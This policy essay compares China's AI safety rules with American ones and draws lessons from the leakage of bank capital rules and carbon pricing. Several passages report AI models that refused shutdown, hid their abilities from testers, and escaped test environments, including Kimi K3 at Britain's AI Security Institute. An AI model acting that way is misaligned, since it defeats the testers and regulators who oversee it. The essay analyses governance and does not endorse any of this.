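Chinese authorities have discussed the loss of human control for several years, mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, written under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the first version, in September 2024, did not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A year later, version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come before this, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

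TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) treats part of this danger as already present. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may do so faster than people can foresee or control. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. One chapter gives safety advice to people who research and develop models, so on paper the framework covers earlier stages of development than the 2023 measures do.

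Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. That gives it more force than advice from a professional body. A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has a reason to follow recommendations from TC260, a committee that the CAC guides. The strength of that reason is unclear, because TC260 also calls innovation the first priority.

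The CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents in May 2026. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at spotting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards provide for outside audits of open models and let developers commission outside safety assessments. Unlike Amodei, China has not proposed placing evaluators inside the companies.

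"Safety" also covers more in these documents than in most Western ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 counts foreign export controls on chips among AI's safety risks. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official concept of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China has so far treated model safety mainly as regime security, and cites a benchmark from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, that grades models on "sensitive politics" such as territorial claims.

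This is a reason to read each Chinese "safety" requirement closely before comparing it with a foreign one. The warnings about escaping agents may still be sincere, since a government that fears losing control of public debate also has good reason to worry about software it can't control.

### The law announced in November 2026

China still has no single national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, together with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system.

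If those standards became binding, they could extend China's minimum safety requirements to training and internal use. But Wang did not specify any duties, dates or penalties. The government first announced an AI law in 2023 but has since preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that one such revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers. The same issue describes TC260's guidelines for responding to AI security incidents, which sort incidents by type and severity.

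In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also called for China to quickly pass special laws on the research, development, use and supervision of AI. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh guesses that a Chinese developer whose agent escaped and hacked a government agency would fare badly even under the existing cybersecurity and counter-espionage laws. That risk probably encourages developers to contain their agents, but it gives them little guidance on how much testing is enough, and it is much smaller if the agent breaks into a company abroad.

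Standards are moving faster than the law. TC260's AI safety working group held its first meeting in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who urged it to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's priorities for the year, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, include safety guardrails, agent safety, human-like chatbots and personal data. In July the authorities began to build a safety benchmark for models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) links the benchmark to worries about data leaks and false answers.

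### What Chinese developers do beyond the rules

Leading Chinese developers have also made promises that no law requires. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and study frontier risks. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by scientists from many countries, mentions these commitments, according to Xu (2026) in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*. Zhipu had already signed a set of international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

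China Media Project quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as seeing "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards. But the Chinese commitments, like the White House accord, carry no penalty for developers that break them. The CAC's review keeps developers from competing by skipping content checks, because none can gain by launching an unreviewed chatbot. Alibaba and DeepSeek must each still guess how carefully the other tests for dangerous abilities, much like the two firms in the opening example.

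The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published China's most detailed frontier risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025. It then tested models from several countries against the framework and reported in July 2025 that none had crossed its red lines, the levels of danger it considers intolerable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February. The laboratory cannot make its competitors delay a release, though Zhou's position at TC260 gives its methods a route into national standards.

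In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. The institute acknowledged that its index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, where companies also rely less on self-regulation because the state regulates them. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked three American companies highest and placed Mistral, which is based in the EU, last. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was "a global problem, not a regional one".

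Mistral ranked below every Chinese company in the index, which is some evidence against judging developers by the laws of their home country.

Chinese testers have found serious problems too. CAICT graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine were "medium risk" and only four did better. CAICT's tests are voluntary and it anonymises most results, so developers seldom have to explain a poor score to customers. In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

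The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University then tested five leading open-weight models and found the basic ingredients of a loss of control already present. She also describes recent safety measures at Tencent, DeepSeek and others, which suggest that companies are responding. Concordia AI notes that ByteDance has also set up a safety department. These improvements are recent and voluntary, and competition could reverse them.

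Not all Chinese experts put loss of control first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a state-affiliated think tank that ranked it a medium-to-low priority. It also describes a scholar who wants the state to have the power to pause dangerous AI, which suggests that he sees no such power in current law.

### What a foreign developer must do in China

Foreign companies must also meet China's rules to enter its market. A foreign company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass the same assessment and registration as Baidu, and its model must give acceptable answers about Taiwan and the Party. If a service from abroad breaks the 2023 measures, the CAC can have it blocked. A foreign company usually also needs a telecoms licence, and China restricts foreign ownership of businesses that hold one.

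A foreign developer cannot easily avoid the review by supplying its model to a Chinese partner. In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies that build a service on someone else's model to use one already registered with the authorities. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a long and difficult process unless they worked with a Chinese group. Apple, which uses American models for its assistant elsewhere, chose Alibaba as its partner for iPhones in China.

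The leading American developers have mostly stayed out of China, partly by choice. OpenAI blocked access from China to its developer tools in July 2024, and Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese control from using its services since September 2025. Because these developers have no profits in China to lose, they have no reason to adopt Chinese rules, however strict.

Even companies that enter the Chinese market have little reason to apply China's rules worldwide. They can limit a filter on political answers to China, or go further and use a different model there, as Apple chose to do.

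### Whether Chinese rules are spreading

China wants other countries to adopt its approach, and it began promoting that approach abroad before it began regulating chatbot developers for frontier risks. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) records that TC260 wrote the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme that China launched in 2023. In July 2025, China released a global action plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's conference in Shanghai describes the plan's safety proposals as detailed, but says it is unclear how they would be carried out.

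TC260 now names the organisation among the authoritative platforms for international work, and in September 2026 Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025, mainly represents China abroad and does not license models at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as part of a growing Chinese interest in catastrophic risk and international coordination.

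China also works less visibly, through standards bodies. On November 24, 2026, its market regulator said that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) lists 29 on common subjects, such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 (about 63%) on the use of AI in particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also announced a guideline on generative AI risks, including deepfakes and the poisoning of training data, that China wrote with several other countries.

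International standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules governments are expected to base technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. A standard that China drafted could therefore become law in countries that never chose to follow China's rules. This has hardly begun for frontier safety, because the subjects announced so far are mostly ordinary industrial ones. Zhou's suggestion that countries recognise one another's safety evaluations could matter more. A Chinese developer might then test a model once and sell it in several countries, which would lower the cost of compliance and give the developer a commercial reason to test.

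Wong and Fedasiuk think that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards abroad, raising costs for American companies. This concern has some merit, because developers train some political refusals into the model itself, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. But users can remove them. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

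Wong and Fedasiuk concede that Chinese diplomacy may have been more performative than substantive so far, but they expect Beijing to gain influence from it anyway. Attendance at Chinese conferences is poor evidence of a Chinese equivalent of the Brussels effect. Better evidence would be a foreign government requiring registration and testing like the CAC's, or a Chinese developer giving customers in Jakarta protections that only Chinese law requires.

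### Does China bind its developers more than America does?

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has the extensive rules that American executives are now asking for. This is right for services offered to the public. China reviews a chatbot before people can use it, holds the provider responsible for its output, and can keep it off the market, which the American state laws cannot do.

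Beijing may also have more power over developers than its written laws suggest. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. A government with that power can make DeepSeek hold back a model without an AI statute. Thorbecke argues that the Party has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they threaten its grip on power, whatever it says about American fearmongering.

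The opposite reading is based on the AI race. California's duties cover models that large developers use internally, while China's equivalent is only advice. A Chinese laboratory can train a model that is good at hacking, use it to build the next one, and publish its weights abroad without passing a mandatory test for dangerous abilities. On present evidence, this reading is closer to the truth about frontier risk. China is stricter than America about what chatbots tell the public, but its written law is weaker on what happens in the laboratory.

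That weakens only part of the American argument about China, because Chinese regulators delay launches much more than training. A technology analyst also told The News International that Beijing was "not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). An American rule that slowed training would still slow only the American side, unless China used its informal powers to slow training too.

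The CAC could settle much of this by publishing its reasons for turning models down. If it had ever refused or delayed a model because it could help with a cyberattack, rather than because of its political output, China's review would already be working as a minimum safety standard for frontier models. The promised AI law would meet most of the critics' objections if its duties began with training, covered weights sent abroad and carried real penalties. Another set of rules for public-facing services would strengthen the critics' case.

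After Kimi K3 escaped from the British test environment, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro. The reason for that cut would be a more immediate check on how much Beijing controls developers. If a Chinese regulator asked for it, Beijing already intervenes in development more than its published rules suggest. If Moonshot acted alone, a less careful rival could decide not to make a similar cut.

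## Measured leakage in bank capital rules and carbon pricing

No one has yet reliably measured how much AI activity a safety floor drives to foreign developers. Economists have measured this kind of leakage in bank lending and industrial carbon emissions, where governments tightened the rules at home while foreign competitors stayed exempt. In Britain, exempt foreign banks replaced about a third of the lending that tighter rules removed. Europe's carbon price pushed less industry abroad than many models predicted, though governments also shielded the industries most likely to leave. Regulators in both fields have since found ways to reach the exempt competitors, and some of these methods could work for AI.

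### Why higher capital requirements restrain lending

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the part that belongs to shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, and riskier loans count as more assets.

If the minimum capital requirement is 10%, a bank with £10 million of capital can make £100 million of loans of average risk. If the regulator raises the minimum to 11%, the bank must find another £1 million of capital or cut its loans to about £91 million. Many banks choose to lend less because selling new shares is expensive, partly because investors suspect that a bank selling shares knows something bad about its loans.

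A higher minimum has this effect only if banks would not have held the extra capital anyway. Similarly, a safety floor changes little for a developer that already tests more than the law requires.

### How foreign branches escaped the British rules

A foreign bank can operate in Britain through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate British company, so the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, set its capital requirement. A branch is legally part of the parent bank, so the parent's home regulator set the requirement. Home regulators typically set it at 8%, while the FSA's requirements averaged 10.8% and reached 23%.

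Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this difference to measure leakage in lending to businesses outside the financial sector. They used confidential quarterly records from 1998 to 2007 for 104 banks under British capital rules and 173 foreign branches outside them.

The main difficulty was separating the rule's effect from everything else that changes lending. If a regulator tightens requirements for banks whose loans are going bad, those banks might have cut lending without any new rule. But the FSA set each bank's requirement separately, based mostly on its organisation, systems and reporting. Aiyar and colleagues found that a bank's loan losses did not predict changes in its requirement. To allow for changes in demand, they tracked employment in the 14 sectors the banks lent to.

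Researchers found that when the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The banks adjusted by lending less and did not noticeably raise more capital.

The economists then compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same sectors, counting only the changes in lending that the capital rules had caused. For every 1% that regulated banks cut, branches lent about 3% more. The average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. Leakage was therefore about

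3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33.

If tighter requirements removed £300 million of lending by regulated banks, branches replaced about £100 million of it, so the rule still achieved two-thirds of its effect.

Aiyar and colleagues think a third is probably a lower bound for leakage, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds. In early follow-up work they found even more leakage inside banking groups that owned both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. These groups seemed to move loans from one to the other. The leakage they found came from lenders outside the rule, and regulated banks did not noticeably take over each other's lost business.

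The evidence on cross-border banking is similar. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2011) found strong evidence that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations, and they warned of a possible race to the bottom. According to a presentation of their work, the claims that banks from 26 countries held on 120 others grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to nearly $34 trillion in 2007.

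But the link between light regulation and bank flows was much stronger where the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. Light rules attracted money mainly to places where banks already wanted to do business. Frontier AI developers are probably at least as selective about location, since they need electricity, advanced chips and skilled engineers as well as a lenient government.

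### Reciprocity between bank regulators

Basel III, the international banking agreement, uses reciprocity for one kind of capital requirement. When lending in a country is growing dangerously fast, that country can order banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The home regulators of foreign banks then apply the same extra requirement to their own banks' lending there. Reciprocity is an alternative to bringing every foreign branch under the host country's own capital rules, which Britain could have tried.

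Suppose Britain sets the extra requirement at 2% and a German bank has a fifth of its business loans in Britain. If no other country where the bank lends has set an extra requirement, the German regulator makes it hold extra capital equal to 0.4% of its risk-weighted assets (a fifth of 2%). The bank gains nothing by lending through a branch, and Britain does not have to regulate the bank's head office in Frankfurt.

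Germany has reasons to cooperate. It will want the same help when German lending overheats, and it doesn't want its own banks to fail because of bad loans in London. Regulators already measure capital in broadly the same way, so the German regulator can apply a British number without adopting the rest of British law. However, Basel III does not oblige countries to copy each other's requirements for individual banks, which are the kind that Aiyar and colleagues studied.

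### The fear that carbon pricing would drive industry abroad

The EU has put a price on industrial carbon emissions since 2005 through its Emissions Trading System. It limits total emissions and issues tradable allowances, and power stations and factories must hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit.

A steelmaker in Turkey doesn't need EU emissions allowances. If European steel becomes more expensive, customers may switch to Turkish steel, or a European company may build its next plant in Turkey. Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home.

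Before they had much data, economists estimated leakage with models of the economy. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected results from 25 such studies of trading systems around the world. The estimates averaged 27% and ranged from −8% to 90%. Leakage can be negative if, for example, cleaner technology developed under the carbon price spreads to factories abroad.

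### What happened to trade and emissions

Most studies of what companies actually did found less leakage. In *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of leakage in either the value of traded goods or the carbon emitted in making them.

Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied multinationals because leakage should be easiest to find there. A company that already has factories on several continents can move production without building new ones. The researchers had emissions by region for 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, of which 261 were subject to the EU emissions trading system. The European share of those 261 companies' emissions did not fall compared with the other companies, as it should have if they had moved production out of Europe.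 The researchers could rule out leakage above 14%. The regulated companies seem to have cut emissions outside Europe as well.

This is good evidence about production moving within a company, but much weaker evidence about a European company losing customers to a foreign rival, which is the greater worry in AI.

Evidence from French manufacturers is also somewhat reassuring on this point. Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner compared regulated manufacturers with similar unregulated ones. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the regulated companies cut emissions by 14% in the system's first phase and 16% in its second, without a detectable fall in jobs or output.

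The most worrying French result is that the carbon price led customers of regulated industries to shift their imports of covered materials towards suppliers outside the EU. *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) compares manufacturers' imports of materials covered by the carbon price, such as steel, cement and chemicals, with their imports of other materials. For the average manufacturer, the carbon price raised the non-EU share of covered imports from 29.7% to 34% by 2019. The shift became statistically significant only from 2013, so earlier studies could easily have missed it.

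That is a change in where imports come from, not a leakage rate of 4.3%. A safety floor might have a similar effect. A European developer could stay in Paris and obey every rule while its customers switched to a foreign model.

Leakage also varies widely between industries. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate is about 3%, but the average is 14% because a few cases have much higher rates. Leakage is highest in small open economies and in high-emission sectors such as basic metals.

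### Investment and free allowances

New investment has moved more than existing production. Chen and colleagues pooled the results of the more reliable studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but a clear effect on investment. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Italian companies under the carbon price opened slightly more subsidiaries abroad and produced noticeably more in the ones they already had. They report that German companies also invested more abroad, but that the effect came mostly from a small group with little heavy equipment to leave behind.

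A steel company will not abandon a working blast furnace because of a modest carbon price, but it may build the next one elsewhere. Watching where AI developers build new data centres may therefore be more useful than watching whether they move their headquarters.

Measured leakage is also low partly because the EU softened the carbon price by giving free allowances to industries it thought might leave. If a cement plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, the price is €50 a tonne and the plant gets 90,000 free allowances, it pays €500,000 instead of €5 million. It still gains €50 from every tonne it cuts, because it can buy one fewer allowance or sell one more. It would also lose the free allowances if it closed, which gives it a reason to stay.

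Chen and colleagues note that most of the trade studies cover years when these free allowances were generous. We can therefore learn little from them about what would happen if industry paid the full price. Leakage can also occur when the price is low. In China's regional trial schemes, where the price averaged only about $5 a tonne, companies moved investment and emissions to places outside the schemes.

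Companies' predictions are a poor substitute for these measurements. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues mention a survey of about 800 manufacturers, in which regulated companies were more likely than others to say they might shrink their European operations because of future carbon prices. The studies of what companies did found much less movement than those answers suggest. AI developers' warnings that they will leave deserve similar caution.

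### How the EU's border charge works

Governments that protect industry with free allowances give up most of the money the carbon price would raise. The EU is now replacing free allowances with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The charge has applied since January 2026 to a short list of goods, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser.

An EU company that imports these goods must declare the emissions from making them. If it has no verified figures from the foreign factory, it uses default values set by the EU. It then buys certificates at a price tied to the price of EU allowances, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad.

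Here is the calculation for 1,000 tonnes of steel, with invented figures and no free allowances left:

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the steel | 1,000 tonnes × 2 | 2,000 tonnes of CO₂ |
| Charge at an EU price of €80 | 2,000 × €80 | €160,000 |
| Carbon price of €20 already paid abroad | 2,000 × €20 | €40,000 |
| Importer pays | €160,000 − €40,000 | €120,000 |

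A European steelmaker with the same emissions would also have paid €160,000 in total, so the foreign one no longer has an advantage in the European market. The actual charge will be much smaller at first, because the EU reduces it to match the remaining free allowances for these goods, which it is phasing out by 2034.

Coster and colleagues simulated a carbon price of €100 a tonne for French manufacturers, with and without a border charge. The carbon price alone cut the emissions from making their materials by 0.42% and shifted purchases towards foreign suppliers. Adding the border charge increased the cut to 3.07% and reversed that shift. The model covers only France and leaves out how other countries might respond.

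The protection raises prices. In the simulation, the price of French manufactured goods rose by 0.87% with the carbon price alone and by 1.42% with both policies. In a summary for the New York Fed, Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2026) add that French companies become less competitive internationally. Carbon Pulse's *Some EU imports face "sizeable" cost hikes due to CBAM* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank expects almost no effect on overall inflation but heavy costs for sectors such as steel and cement in some countries.

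The border charge also does not protect European companies' sales outside the EU. A German steelmaker pays the EU carbon price on steel it sells in Brazil, while a Turkish competitor selling there does not. Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026), in a paper for Germany's environment agency, warn that this problem will grow as free allowances disappear. They assess remedies including refunding the carbon cost of exports and paying for cleaner factories.

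### Whether exporting countries have adopted carbon prices

In the steel example, the exporting country could raise its carbon price from €20 to €80. The exporter would then owe the EU nothing and would pay the €120,000 to its own government instead. The border charge therefore gives other countries a financial reason to copy the policy, much like a de jure Brussels effect.

The best-known evidence that trading partners will adopt carbon pricing in response to the EU's carbon price on imports is a forecast. *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), from the German climate research institute PIK, describes a study that modelled their responses. Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea were the most likely to adopt carbon pricing. If they did, the policy would avoid 73% more emissions than if the EU acted alone. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental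 magazine, reports that without a border charge, rising emissions elsewhere could offset a substantial share of the EU's gains.

There is less evidence from what governments have done. South Korea and Canada had carbon markets before the EU's carbon border charge began, so the charge does not explain why those markets exist. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up an emissions trading system. The timing is consistent with EU influence, but Turkey had been preparing a carbon market for years. Importers do not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027, so it is too early to judge how governments will respond to the cost.

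### What carries over to AI

British capital rules kept about two-thirds of their effect after leakage, and the European carbon price probably kept more. These results are a good reason to doubt that a national safety floor must fail because foreign developers are exempt. Both came from rules with moderate costs, so they apply best to light duties like those in the American state laws. They are much weaker evidence about a rule that would delay a frontier model by several months.

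Leakage rates are a good guide to lost benefit only when harm rises roughly in line with activity. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so leakage of 20% cancels 20% of the benefit. If 20% of AI customers moved to an untested model, the lost benefit might be small for everyday errors but very large for misuse, because the harm from misuse depends little on the number of users.

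AI also differs from banking and the industries covered by carbon pricing in that being first might be decisive, and leakage rates from those industries don't include that danger. A British bank that loses a customer to a foreign branch can win the customer back next year. But if a foreign developer automated AI research first because its rivals had to wait, relaxing the rules afterwards might not let them regain the lead.

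AI services cross borders far more easily than steel. Electricity may be a closer comparison, because it travels by wire and a buyer can change supplier without moving anything. Chen and colleagues found some evidence that American regional carbon markets increased generation in neighbouring states that the markets did not cover. They cite a model estimate of 45% leakage from California's system.

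From the start, the EU AI Act has covered foreign developers that sell in Europe, while EU carbon pricing went twenty years without a similar rule for imports. But the Act does not bind a Chinese rival in other markets, just as EU carbon pricing does not bind the foreign producers a German steelmaker competes with in Brazil.

Each remedy has a rough equivalent in AI:

| Remedy | Nearest AI equivalent | Main obstacle |
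|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A developer's home regulator checks its models against the rules of each country where it offers them | Governments have no common measure of safety and little trust in each other's tests |
| Free allowances | The government pays for safety tests or carries them out itself | Money can't replace time lost in a race |
| Border charge | Foreign developers prove that they did the required safety work, or pay for what is missing | Nobody knows what a missing test is worth, and downloads bypass customs |
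| Refunds for exporters | The government pays part of the testing cost for models sold abroad | Developers might claim money for tests they would have done anyway |

Parts of the first two already exist as proposals. Zhou Bowen's idea that countries recognise one another's safety evaluations is a step towards reciprocity, but it would work only if both sides tested for the same dangers. A Chinese certificate for acceptable political answers would not help a European regulator worried about cyberattacks. CNAS's proposal that the US government quickly test new Chinese models would spare American companies some of the cost, as free allowances do.

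A government can refund the carbon cost of exported steel without making the steel more dangerous. But if it let AI developers skip safety tests on models for export, criminals could use those models against people in any country, including the one that wrote the rule. It would be safer for the government to pay for the tests.

A direct charge for missing safety work seems the least promising option. The EU can multiply tonnes of carbon by a price, but spending on tests doesn't reliably measure safety. A developer that spends €10 million on poor tests may leave its model more dangerous than one that spends €1 million on good ones. The EU's default values are easier to adapt. A regulator could treat a model without credible test results as if it had failed the tests, which would give a developer with a safe model a reason to prove its safety.

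### Certifying countries and restricting their trade

The most developed proposal restricts trade instead of imposing a charge. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety standards for AI and could enforce them. Member countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

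The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, assesses countries' controls against money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak. National regulators would still deal with the companies, as bank regulators do under reciprocity. That should make the plan easier for governments to accept, because they would not have to show their developers' secrets to foreign inspectors.

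Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Countries usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this condition a country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would risk losing its own certificate.

The plan could put pressure on China that a rule on selling models could not. DeepSeek may have almost no European revenue to lose, but China sells the EU more than €500 billion of goods a year. If 2% of those goods depended on AI covered by the ban, €10 billion of trade would be at risk. Chinese carmakers and electronics companies would have a reason to ask Beijing for stricter rules on AI developers.

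But a threat that large is hard to believe. The EU would have to block products that its own consumers and companies want, and China could retaliate. The ban would also be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell which model helped design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The EU's border charge began with a few bulk materials for a similar reason, and an AI ban might start with products whose software regulators already inspect, such as medical devices.

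Hardly any country would qualify for certification today. In the version Trager and colleagues sketch, certified countries would require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Their example threshold for models is 10^24 operations, low enough to have covered DeepSeek-V3. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to train a frontier model, and China's reviews begin only at public launch. The first members would have to pass much stricter laws at home before they could demand them of other countries.

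Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join later. In carbon pricing, much depends on who joins. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, with nearly all leading developers in the United States and China. A group without China could still set common standards for American and European companies, but it would leave out the rival those companies most often give as their reason to hurry.
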